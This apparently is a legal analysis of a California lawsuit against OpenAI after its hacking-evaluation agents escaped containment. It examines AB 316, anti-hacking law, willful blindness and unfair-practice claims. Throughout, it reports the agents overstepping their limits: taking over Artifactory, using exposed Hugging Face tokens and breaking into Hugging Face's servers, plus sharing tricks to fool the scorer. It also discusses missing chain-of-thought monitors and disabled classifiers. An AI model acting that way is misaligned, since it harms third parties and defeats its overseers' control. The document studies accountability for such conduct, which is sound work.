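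The most sensible way to reconcile the two is to look at what OpenAI wants the evidence to prove. OpenAI could not avoid responsibility simply by arguing that an agent made the decision, but AB 316 permits it to argue that a careful AI company would not have expected agents to make that decision. That argument would be hard to win because agents had already taken over Artifactory on June 26, and OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7.

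### The same break-in as negligence and as a knowing violation

Assembly staff explained the bill with an imaginary company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. The company skips safety tests to save money, and a car using its software speeds up at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. They wrote that under AB 316, the pedestrian would win by showing flaws in the design or testing, whatever the AI "decided" to do.

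Hugging Face could bring a similar claim against OpenAI. It would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its losses. It might argue that a careful company would not have restarted the evaluations in July without better containment.

AB 316 bars OpenAI's best argument about causation, which is that its testing merely gave the agents an opportunity and that their own decision to attack Hugging Face was the real cause. The trial would therefore focus on how carefully OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI could still defend its precautions, argue that the attack was unforeseeable, or point out that California generally does not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

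LASST instead alleges a knowing violation of the CDAFA. AB 316 helps it argue that OpenAI caused the access by launching the agents with impossible tasks and without cyber classifiers, just as it would help Hugging Face. Even if the judge accepts that argument, LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly and without permission.

OpenAI's staff could testify that they did not know the agents were inside Hugging Face until July 20. AB 316 would not exclude this testimony, because it concerns what people at the company knew and does not depend on the claim that the AI caused the harm by itself. LASST might object that the staff did not know only because the agents acted autonomously, so the testimony amounts to the defense that AB 316 forbids. A judge is unlikely to accept this objection, because it would make AB 316 presume that a defendant knew what happened, when the law only bars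 one defense.

The legislative record supports OpenAI here. Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims and that defendants may present evidence in reply. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill did not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also explained that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability", though LASST can quote the heading above that explanation, which is about ensuring that developers and deployers are responsible for AI harms.

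### Does AB 316 apply to this lawsuit?

AB 316 is written for cases in which an AI harmed the plaintiff. The plaintiff here is LASST, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and LASST's harm is the staff time it spent explaining the attack. Read very literally, AB 316 would only stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents autonomously used up that staff time, which OpenAI has no reason to argue. OpenAI could still argue that the agents autonomously broke into Hugging Face.

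LASST can answer that these events belong to one chain. If the break-in caused its staff to drop other work, then a defense that the agents alone caused the break-in is also a defense that they alone caused LASST's loss. Krell's stated purpose also helps LASST, since she wanted a legal entity to answer for an AI that violates the law. The dispute may matter less than it seems, because a judge who decides that LASST lost money or property because of the hack will probably also find that the hack harmed LASST. Without such a loss, the judge will dismiss the case for lack of standing.

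OpenAI might also argue that AB 316 applies only to tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, and not to a UCL case that seeks only an injunction. The section it added to the Civil Code is near California's general negligence rule, and Assembly staff discussed it almost entirely in terms of torts such as defamation and medical malpractice.

The wording favors LASST on this point, because the section applies "in an action" and does not mention damages. California's Code of Civil Procedure defines an action to include a proceeding for the "prevention of a wrong", which fits a suit for an injunction. Staff of the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also wrote that the bill "applies to any civil action".

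OpenAI probably can't avoid AB 316 by arguing that the CDAFA is a criminal statute, because LASST's suit is civil. AB 316 concerns civil cases, so a company prosecuted under the CDAFA could presumably still argue that its AI acted alone. OpenAI could claim that the same defense should be available against LASST because LASST's suit relies on a criminal offense.

The answer could affect a second case. In November, Whitmer of LASST and Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow filed another UCL suit seeking only an injunction. They filed it in San Francisco on behalf of four advocacy groups, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents acting "without human control". AB 316 lets the plaintiffs emphasize this without giving the companies a defense,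 but the same description makes it harder to show that anyone at a company knew what a particular agent was doing.

AB 316 is much less relevant to what the agents did in May and June. It does not make an agent's earlier acts count against a company, and it contains no rule about patterns of conduct, so LASST would have to show why each episode matters.

The May 26 episode, when agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository, might be a separate CDAFA violation, but LASST's staff were responding to the July hack, so it would be hard to say that the May episode harmed LASST. The June 26 takeover affected OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, and a company does not break the anti-hacking law by allowing access to its own computers.

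These episodes are more useful as evidence. They suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen another escape, and AB 316 still allows both sides to present evidence about foreseeability. They may also be relevant to what OpenAI knew and whether an injunction is needed. LASST does not need to prove a pattern, because one unlawful business act is enough to violate the UCL.

### Treating the agents as tools

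Even if AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, LASST still needs a reason to treat the break-in as OpenAI's act. One possible reason is that an agent is a tool of whoever uses it. The Ninth Circuit panel took this view of Perplexity's assistant, and the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's staff applied it to AI in general, writing that AI systems "are not responsible actors". The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, similarly treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

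*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) gives this view some support. Klonick, a law professor, wrote it a week after OpenAI admitted its role. She argued that the company had disabled its own safeguards and set up its containment badly, and that its apology also served as an advertisement because it described brilliant models forcing their way out. She preferred the simpler explanation that the models "escaped because someone left the door open." She cited security experts who agreed, including Dan Guido of the firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident a containment failure.

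Klonick's explanation makes it easy to blame OpenAI for carelessness, but carelessness is not enough for LASST's main claim. She also wrote that there was "no clear liability" for the harm to Hugging Face and called for new liability rules. She did not discuss AB 316, which makes California law on liability somewhat clearer than she suggested, at least for a negligence claim.

The committee's analysis partly supports OpenAI's argument that the agents had stopped doing what it asked. The staff expected that AI would sometimes act in ways that its owner didn't want and that couldn't be traced to a human design choice. LASST can reply that OpenAI's choices are easy to trace here, because it selected the tasks, the safeguards and the network.

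### Employer liability

If human employees had carried out the hack, LASST could have relied on the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. If a court treated the agents like employees, LASST could also use those statements to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job.

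OpenAI could be liable even if its agents disobeyed it. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the California Supreme Court explained that an employee's crime can fall within the scope of the job even if the employer never authorized it. The hospital won because its technician's reasons for sexually assaulting a patient were personal and unconnected to his work. OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on the work OpenAI had given them, so their actions were much more closely connected to their work.

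The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's staff foresaw this dispute when they asked whether the owners of rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties. They left that question for later. They also asked how claims that require intent would work when an AI was the source of the harm, and AB 316 resolves neither question.

A more basic objection is that the law recognizes only persons as employees. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, written before the hack, supports designing AI to obey the law but acknowledges that it is unclear how an AI could break the law at all, since legal duties apply to persons. If an agent cannot commit a wrong, its employer cannot be liable for the agent's wrong.

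A California appeals court also held in *Emery v. Visa International* (2002) that a UCL claim cannot rest on vicarious liability, meaning liability for someone else's wrong. The defendant must have taken part in the practice and controlled it. The court therefore refused to hold Visa liable for merchants who used its payment network to sell illegal lottery tickets. LASST can say that OpenAI took part by running the agents on its own computers, while Visa had no comparable role in the merchants' sales. OpenAI would answer that it had lost control of the agents. Employer liability therefore looks like LASST's weakest route.

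### Causing the access

LASST's best argument still rests on the CDAFA's phrase "causes to be accessed", which a court can apply without deciding whether an agent is a tool, an employee or something new. AB 316 is most useful for this argument, because Assembly staff wanted to prevent companies from treating an AI's conduct as an "independent cause".

OpenAI may still present other evidence about causation, such as the flaw in Artifactory, the Modal customer's unprotected application and Hugging Face's failure to act on an early alert. In a damages case, proof that others were partly at fault could reduce what OpenAI had to pay. LASST is not asking for damages, so OpenAI would have to show that these failures mattered so much that its own decisions were not a cause of the break-in. OpenAI is unlikely to show this, because the attack would not have happened if it had not launched the agents.

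The attorney general's suit also focuses on OpenAI's own conduct. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), Bonta blames the hack on the company's lack of safeguards. LASST has the harder task of linking similar failures to a knowing violation, although its complaint, as quoted by Law360, accuses OpenAI of having "straightforwardly violated California law".

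### Proposals to change the rule

The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes removing this difficulty by changing the law to treat everything an AI does as an act of the company that deployed it. Where liability depends on intent, a court would ask whether the AI had intent, even if no person at the company did. The post concludes that the law should treat OpenAI as if OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face.

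LASST would have a very strong case under that rule, because METR found many agents that recognized what they were doing. The argument for the rule is that the party best able to prevent harm will invest in prevention if it cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody was at fault. But the rule could also make a company liable for a deliberate wrong that none of its staff intended or knew about. A San Francisco judge cannot adopt the rule just because it might be good policy.

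In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) suggests borrowing from the law on unusually dangerous activities, the source of the strict liability that LASST had defended in its pathogen brief. That approach would suit a damages claim by Hugging Face better than LASST's claim, which would still depend on the CDAFA.

The same uncertainty applies to the private code that the agents copied. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) reported that the download had raised questions about whether intellectual property law makes AI developers responsible for autonomous agents. To show direct copyright infringement, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI knew of the infringement, but courts still ask whether the defendant itself did the copying. LASST could not bring that claim because it does not own the code.

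## What OpenAI knew and which safeguards it had switched off

Even if OpenAI's decisions caused the break-in, LASST still has to prove that the company acted "knowingly", which is the hardest part of its anti-hacking claim. OpenAI's staff seem to have realized only on July 20 that their agents had been inside Hugging Face, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

### What "knowingly" means

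Under section 7 of California's Penal Code, people act knowingly if they know the facts that make their conduct an offense, even if they do not know it is illegal. OpenAI therefore could not defend itself by saying its staff had never heard of the CDAFA. LASST has to show that the staff knew the relevant facts, which under subdivision (c)(7) include at least that OpenAI's agents were accessing someone's computer. It may also have to show that the staff knew the access was unauthorized. That would not be much harder, since nobody at OpenAI could have thought that Hugging Face had agreed to let the agents run commands on its servers.

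Section 502 requires more than carelessness. California's false advertising law covers businesses that should have known their claims were untrue, but the legislature did not write that standard into section 502.

Section 20 of the Penal Code requires the act and the mental state to occur together. The access ended on July 13, so what OpenAI learned on July 20 cannot make that access knowing.

LASST could try to avoid these problems by arguing that "knowingly" describes only OpenAI's own actions. On that reading, it would be enough that OpenAI knowingly launched the agents without cyber classifiers and that this caused the access. A judge is unlikely to accept this, because people do almost everything at work knowingly in that sense. A programmer who released an update with an unnoticed bug would commit a crime if the bug made customers' computers connect to the wrong server.

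### Whose knowledge counts

Section 2332 of the Civil Code treats a company as having notice of whatever its representatives know and ought to pass on. If an engineer had watched an AI agent break into another company's servers, OpenAI could not escape liability by showing that the engineer never told Sam Altman.

The law is less settled when several employees each know only some of the facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as federal law required. A federal appeals court in Boston let the jury combine what different employees knew about the reporting rules. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to allow this in a fraud case against a government contractor, because a company could then be liable for knowingly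 doing something wrong even if no single person knew about it.

LASST would probably need to combine what different people at OpenAI knew. An internal team saw one warning in May, on-call staff saw another in June, and the people who handled the July 5 incident seem not to have known the full significance of either.

LASST also has to prove knowledge separately for the OpenAI Foundation. The published evidence concerns people who ran or monitored research and does not suggest that anyone at the Foundation knew about the agents' behavior before the break-in.

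### Running the tests without cyber classifiers

In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI wrote that it had "intentionally not enabled" the protections it uses on released models, because it wanted to test hacking ability. The models were also less likely to refuse requests for help with hacking.

These tests lacked three safeguards. Cyber classifiers block dangerous hacking tasks. System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, can tell it to stay within certain limits. In automatic review, which OpenAI's coding products offer, a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

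After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal setup and system prompt. This suggests that the missing safeguards were very important, but it does not show that staff knew this in July, before the test existed.

### Setting tasks the agents could not solve

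OpenAI chose to use ExploitGym, but it probably did not intend to give agents impossible tasks. METR says the test's developers, who cannot always tell whether a weakness is exploitable, did not include these tasks on purpose.

OpenAI had some reason to expect the problem, since the test's builders had suspected it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could also have seen from its own results which tasks its models kept failing. However, it says it counted the 198 unsolved tasks during its investigation after the break-in, when it also found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

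OpenAI was more deliberate about how much time it gave the agents. It let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow, to find the limits of their ability. The research model behind most of the attack had also undergone training meant to make it persistent. OpenAI's staff therefore knew that they were giving persistent models a lot of time, but there is no published evidence that they knew this made a break-in more likely. OpenAI later found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

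### How closely OpenAI was watching

OpenAI had AI monitors that might have caught the agents by reading their chains of thought and flagging signs of misbehavior. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI says they did not run on these evaluations.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is a damaging admission that an earlier warning was possible, but it is weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have detected in July, because OpenAI later improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

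*Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the journalist Casey Newton's complaint that OpenAI "essentially left its models unattended for days on end". This strongly criticizes OpenAI for carelessness, but it makes actual knowledge harder to prove, because if nobody was watching the agents, OpenAI probably did not see them enter Hugging Face.

OpenAI says that around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw several instances of internet access that the company had not allowed. The company has not said who was on the team or whom they told. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on June 11 with the message board still in place.

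On June 27, the monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a systematic search for ways into other machines on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines, but let the evaluation continue.

News reports have sometimes blurred these events. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. But OpenAI traces the May message board to training runs, and the documented decision to let an evaluation continue came a month later. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The difference between missing a warning and failing to act on it matters in court,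 because a company that missed a warning did not know about it. The June 27 alert is better evidence for LASST because staff investigated it and understood much of what the agents were doing.

### Taking Artifactory offline on July 5

By July 5 OpenAI knew it had a serious security problem. After the outage, its responders found an unauthorized administrator account, along with unauthorized storage areas and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory.

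They took the compromised copy offline that day and preserved its storage. Over July 5 and 6 they removed the shared password from new research jobs, blocked the paths the agents had used and restricted the requests agents could make. On July 6 they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know then that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered. But on-call responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. Either they did not pass the information on or their leaders did not understand it. LASST could argue under section 2332 that OpenAI knew anyway, because on-call security staff ought to tell their leaders about something like this.

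### Resuming the tests on July 7

The restart is probably LASST's best evidence. OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over a shared tool meant to limit their internet access, and two days later it resumed hacking tests without adding chain-of-thought monitors or turning the cyber classifiers back on.

OpenAI can argue that it had fixed the problem it knew about. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt tool failed. When agents got out again on July 8, they used a different flaw, which OpenAI says nobody had known about.

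Still, the restart looks hasty. OpenAI had fixed one flaw without understanding how the agents had worked together to exploit it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue. If staff saw the June takeover the same way, they may have fixed the software without asking what the agents would try next.

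OpenAI's public account of the restart does not identify who approved it or mention any objections. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. METR's investigation does not supply this information because OpenAI's response was outside its scope. LASST would have to get the messages and approvals from OpenAI.

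### What the evidence supports

Critics of OpenAI claim that it deliberately weakened its safeguards, that it knew agents were leaving the test environment, and that it knew they were breaking into Hugging Face. These three claims are easy to confuse. Law360's summary of the lawsuit, for example, does not separate the missing safeguards from OpenAI's alleged knowledge of rogue agents.

The claim that OpenAI had switched off safeguards is true, at least for the cyber classifiers and refusals. OpenAI admitted this within a day of linking its agents to the hack.

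The evidence that OpenAI knew agents were leaving the test environment is mixed. Some staff knew about unauthorized internet access in late May, and others knew by July 5 that agents had taken over Artifactory. Nothing published so far shows that anyone knew the agents were online again between July 8 and July 13.

No public evidence supports the claim that OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face during the attack. On July 17 OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, which would have been very strange if it had known its own agents were responsible. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI employees first saw signs of the escape over the weekend of July 18 and 19.

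### Does LASST have to prove that OpenAI knew about Hugging Face?

LASST probably does not have to show that OpenAI knew the victim's name. Subdivision (c)(7) covers access to "any computer", and a hacker who breaks into a server without knowing who owns it still violates the law.

But LASST has to show that OpenAI knew its agents were getting into other people's computers without permission, or at least that they were practically certain to do so. Knowing that agents had left the test environment is not enough. When agents got online on July 8, they first opened a bug-tracking page, which broke OpenAI's rules, but the page was public and anyone may read it.

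The plaintiff's most promising evidence could come from May. On May 13, an agent used an exposed Hugging Face user token to search for a missing file, and agents used exposed tokens again on May 26. OpenAI does not say whether the internal team that saw unauthorized internet access in late May also saw the tokens being used. If it did, someone at OpenAI knew six weeks before the break-in that its agents would use other people's credentials on Hugging Face.

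Even that might not be enough, because staff could have known that the problem might recur without knowing that it would. OpenAI had made fixes before July 7, and LASST would have to show that staff knew those fixes would not work.

According to Constantin, the complaint also lists intrusions at other organizations. These became known after July, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI knew when it restarted the tests, unless internal records show that someone had found out about them earlier.

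### Willful blindness

LASST claims, in the alternative, that OpenAI avoided finding out. The best-known definition of this, called willful blindness, comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company copied a French company's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any patents without telling the lawyer it was a copy. The Court treated this willful blindness as knowledge of the patent.

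Under that decision, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, which means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. The decision concerned federal patent law, so a California judge would not have to apply exactly the same test. But the Court took the idea from criminal cases, and a looser test would make it hard to tell a knowing violation from a careless one.

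LASST would have trouble proving either part of the test. The May and June warnings might have led staff to believe that agents could escape again, but it is much harder to show that anyone thought agents were probably breaking into another company.

OpenAI also does not seem to have deliberately avoided learning what was happening. It investigated the alerts on June 27 and July 5, preserved the compromised storage and reported the flaw to JFrog, all of which would have been unwise for a company that wanted to stay ignorant. Rebuilding Artifactory cleared the message board, but OpenAI describes that as a side effect.

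OpenAI's lack of chain-of-thought monitors could help LASST, depending on why it wasn't running them. If a manager refused to run them because of what they might reveal, a court could well find that OpenAI was willfully blind. If OpenAI left them off to save computing power, or because nobody thought of using them, it was only careless.

OpenAI has come close to admitting carelessness. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". California's rules of evidence allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it, and the blog post's wording would be valuable in a negligence case, but LASST's main claim requires proof of more than carelessness.

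### Was OpenAI right to test this way?

OpenAI's defense of reduced refusals is reasonable, though limited. A developer needs to know whether a model could attack the target before deciding what protections to release it with, and it learns little about that if the model refuses to try. The cyber classifiers, whose absence LASST emphasizes in its complaint, would also have made the test pointless, since OpenAI says they would have flagged the models' work on the ExploitGym tasks as unsafe.

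OpenAI also says the environment was supposed to contain the agents. Its July 21 post called it "highly isolated", and the company says it had tested the environment beforehand, which supports its claim that the escape was unintended.

However, OpenAI could have kept chain-of-thought monitors running and still measured the model's full hacking ability, because monitors that alert staff need not stop a model from attacking its assigned target. Forlini reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that people can lose track "of any one dimension" in which a model is very capable. That is a weak excuse here, since the purpose of the test was to measure hacking.

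The argument about containment also weakened over time. Before May, OpenAI could reasonably rely on a test environment that it had checked. By July 7, agents had reached the internet and taken over Artifactory. With the other safeguards off, OpenAI depended almost entirely on containment, which it had seen fail.

These points make OpenAI look negligent, and perhaps reckless. They could help LASST under the unfair prong, which does not require knowledge, but they show only that OpenAI took a risk, not that it knew about the break-in.

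### The federal hacking law

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act sets a higher standard than the CDAFA. Its main offense applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Congress changed the word from "knowingly" in 1986 to avoid punishing people for mistaken or careless access. California's legislature used "knowingly" when it rewrote section 502 the following year.

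If OpenAI had known that its agents were entering Hugging Face and let them continue, it might have violated the California law even if it had not wanted them there. But a federal prosecutor would probably have to show that OpenAI intended them to get in. Proving willful blindness would not be enough, because it can substitute for knowledge but not for intention.

The best-known case about an experiment that got out of control is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, created the Morris worm to show how weak the early internet's security was. He did not want it to disrupt the computers it reached, so he designed it to check whether a machine already had a copy. But he feared that administrators would defeat this check by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was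 far too high, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centers crashed or stopped responding. An anonymous message with instructions for stopping the worm came too late to help much.

Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage. A federal appeals court in New York disagreed, holding that "intentionally" in the law at that time applied to the access, not the damage. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

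This decision helps LASST in one respect. Morris did not know which computers his program would reach, but that made no difference because he meant it to spread to computers where he had no account. Likewise, if OpenAI had meant its agents to break into other companies, it could not defend itself by saying it had never singled out Hugging Face.

On the main issue, though, *Morris* helps OpenAI. Robert Morris intended the access but not the damage, while OpenAI seems to have intended neither. The court did not hold that hacking law makes people responsible for every experiment that escapes.

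### Should prosecutors have charged OpenAI?

The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that the federal law applies anyway, and some other commentators agree. Schneier's comparison with the Morris worm raises a question of fairness. Morris got a criminal record for an experiment he did not mean to cause harm. It would be hard to defend a rule that treated a student more harshly than a large company whose program did something more invasive.

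The best answer is that Morris meant his program to get in. A prosecutor would have to prove OpenAI's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than LASST faces in its civil suit. Prosecutors might also worry that charging OpenAI, which published much of the evidence against itself, would make other AI companies less open.

Forlini wrote in July that Hugging Face had reportedly told the FBI about the attack, and that the FBI declined to comment. Coverage of LASST's lawsuit mentions no criminal charge against OpenAI.

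Justice Department policy would make a federal prosecution difficult. Since 2022 the department has told prosecutors not to charge someone with unauthorized access unless the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. The policy also protects good-faith security research, but OpenAI would have trouble using that exception because it was testing its own models and had no plan to look for flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

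## The claim that OpenAI's testing was an unfair business practice

If LASST cannot prove that OpenAI knew about the break-in, it can still argue that the way OpenAI ran its tests was unfair. The UCL's unfair prong can cover a practice even if it breaks no other law, and a plaintiff does not have to prove knowledge or intent. LASST would still need standing and would have to meet a standard for unfairness that California's courts have disagreed about for more than 20 years.

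LASST also has to keep this claim distinct from the anti-hacking claim. Some federal judges in California have held that an unfairness claim fails if it rests on exactly the same conduct as a failed claim under another prong, as in *Hadley v. Kellogg Sales* (2017). State judges do not have to follow those rulings, but it would be safer for LASST to challenge OpenAI's decisions about testing, such as switching off the cyber classifiers and resuming the tests on July 7, than the break-in itself.

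### What "unfair" means

The legislature did not define "unfair." In *Cel-Tech*, phone sellers complained that a mobile network was selling handsets below cost to win subscribers. The California Supreme Court held that when a company sues a direct competitor for anticompetitive conduct, "unfair" means conduct that threatens competition or violates the policy or spirit of antitrust law. The court did not say what the word means when consumers sue.

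State appeals courts have since used three tests in consumer cases. Axelrad (2025), in *'Unfairness' in consumer protection cases*, sorts the decisions, and The UCL Practitioner's *Three-way split on "unfair" conduct* (2020) gives the tests their usual names:

- Under the balancing test, a judge weighs the usefulness of the defendant's conduct against the seriousness of the harm to the victim. The judge also considers whether the conduct is immoral, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers.
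- Under the tethering test, the plaintiff must tie the claim to a public policy found in a specific statute, regulation or constitutional provision.
- Under the Section 5 test, named after part of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

LASST does not compete with OpenAI and, as far as the coverage shows, is not suing as a customer. A judge would probably use one of the consumer tests, because the court limited its *Cel-Tech* rule to competitors.

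The California Supreme Court did not choose between the tests when it decided *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System* (2024), and it described the standard in consumer cases as "currently unsettled". Taylor Capito had visited an emergency room twice and argued that the hospital should have warned her about a separate fee before treating her. The California Attorney General (2024) supported her and urged the court to adopt the balancing test because it is flexible. The court ruled for the hospital.

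When appeals courts disagree, a California trial judge may choose which to follow. The two sides can also avoid the dispute by accepting the same test. When the dating app Tinder was sued for charging older users more, neither side contested the balancing test, so the appeals court applied it, according to The UCL Practitioner's *New opinion addresses UCL unlawful and unfair prongs* (2018).

A judge would decide the whole claim without a jury. Cantil-Sakauye (2020) confirmed that rule for all UCL cases in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court*, and Margulies (2020) criticized it from business defendants' point of view in *California High Court Imperils Jury-Trial Right in Civil Litigation*. Because the standard is so loose, the outcome would depend heavily on how one judge sees OpenAI's conduct.

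### LASST's argument about who pays

According to Lotz, LASST calls "OpenAI's insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" a fundamentally unfair business practice. Externalizing a harm means leaving other people to bear it. OpenAI learned how well its models could hack, while Hugging Face paid to rebuild its machines and investigate the attack.

LASST supports this claim with an open letter that OpenAI signed on August 27, the day after publishing its technical report. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 other companies also signed the letter. The signatories warn that attacks using AI will become much more common and sophisticated within months.

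OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organization to treat cyber defense as more urgent than anything except its critical operations. Each should fix its worst weaknesses, replace or upgrade old systems, and demand better security in whatever it buys or builds. The paper also asks security companies to keep testing defenses against the most capable AI. It asks governments to pay for defenses at essential services that cannot afford them, and to "impose costs on attackers".

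The letter does not mention the July break-in. LASST's point is that a company whose agents had just attacked another business was telling everyone else to spend more on protection. CPO Magazine's *"Limited Window" to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort* similarly called OpenAI perhaps the party most directly responsible for the change in the threat. Brockman, OpenAI's president, drew a different lesson from the incident. He wrote in *The Defender's Window* that every company's aging technology hides serious flaws, which defenders must find before attackers do.

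The letter is weak evidence of unfairness, though. Brockman points out that other companies have released open-weight models with hacking abilities, so organizations would need better defenses even if OpenAI stopped testing. The signatories also ask leading AI companies to contribute "significant funding" and hands-on support. Hugging Face itself signed the letter, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

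A less prominent passage could be more useful to LASST. In it, the signatories want AI companies to make agents "traceable and accountable" and to share good methods of continuous monitoring. OpenAI had no chain-of-thought monitors on the July tests. A judge might read the passage as OpenAI's own description of responsible practice, although OpenAI endorsed it only after the break-in.

LASST should avoid claiming that signing the letter was itself unfair. California's anti-SLAPP law lets defendants ask a court to strike claims based on statements about public issues. LASST could largely avoid that problem by using the letter only as evidence about the testing.

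OpenAI can also answer that Hugging Face already has a legal way to recover its costs and has chosen not to use it. As part of the companies' own arrangements, OpenAI has added Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders access to its cyber tools, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes. But nothing published shows that OpenAI has paid for the cleanup, and LASST can fairly say that a company has still shifted a cost onto its victim when the victim has business reasons not to sue.

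### Weighing the harm against the value of testing

The balancing test probably suits LASST best, since it allows a judge to consider everything OpenAI did, including its reasons.

The harm to Hugging Face was real but limited, since its public models and datasets seem to have been untouched. LASST would stress that it could have been much worse, because developers around the world download software and models from the platform. OpenAI would reply that the judge should weigh the actual harm.

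On the other side, measuring dangerous abilities before release benefits the public as well as OpenAI, which makes it hard to call testing in general unfair. Those abilities can change quickly. In capture-the-flag contests, where a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*.

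The outcome may therefore depend on how the judge defines the practice. If the practice is testing models for hacking ability, OpenAI should win. If it is continuing those tests on a network that agents had recently escaped, that practice is much less useful, because OpenAI has to justify the missing precautions rather than the whole program.

OpenAI could probably have learned the same things with safer containment. It could have given each agent a separate, fixed copy of the packages, on machines with no route to the internet, instead of letting agents share Artifactory. The agents would then have had no shared place to leave messages and no way to escape the test environment. Some tasks would have failed for lack of a package, and preparing the copies would have taken time, but these drawbacks seem modest.

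Better containment might have made the results more accurate, because it is harder to tell what agents can do when they share tricks for fooling the scorer. So OpenAI's strongest defense of its methods, that it needed accurate measurements, does little to justify the shared copy of Artifactory.

OpenAI could respond that this criticism is easy to make in hindsight, and that other companies had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models broke into three outside organizations during a test, and Meta reported something similar, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). This suggests that containment is difficult, but a common practice can still be unfair. The defense is also weaker for OpenAI's conduct after July 5, when the company knew that its own containment had failed.

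The Irish Times also reported that OpenAI was tightening security to stop models from breaking out of tests. California's Evidence Code would bar LASST from using those improvements to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, so that companies are not afraid to fix problems. LASST could try to use them for a narrower purpose, such as showing that better containment was feasible if OpenAI denied it.

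### Finding a policy in California law

A general claim that OpenAI behaved irresponsibly would not pass the tethering test. In *Gregory v. Albertson's* (2002), a shopper objected that a supermarket chain was keeping the lease on an empty store to shut out rivals. She lost because she could not tie her complaint to a policy in any particular law.

The CDAFA is a better starting point for LASST. The legislature opened that law by declaring that it wanted to give people, businesses and government agencies more protection from unauthorized access to their computers. Tests that repeatedly let agents into other people's systems conflict with that aim, even if nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

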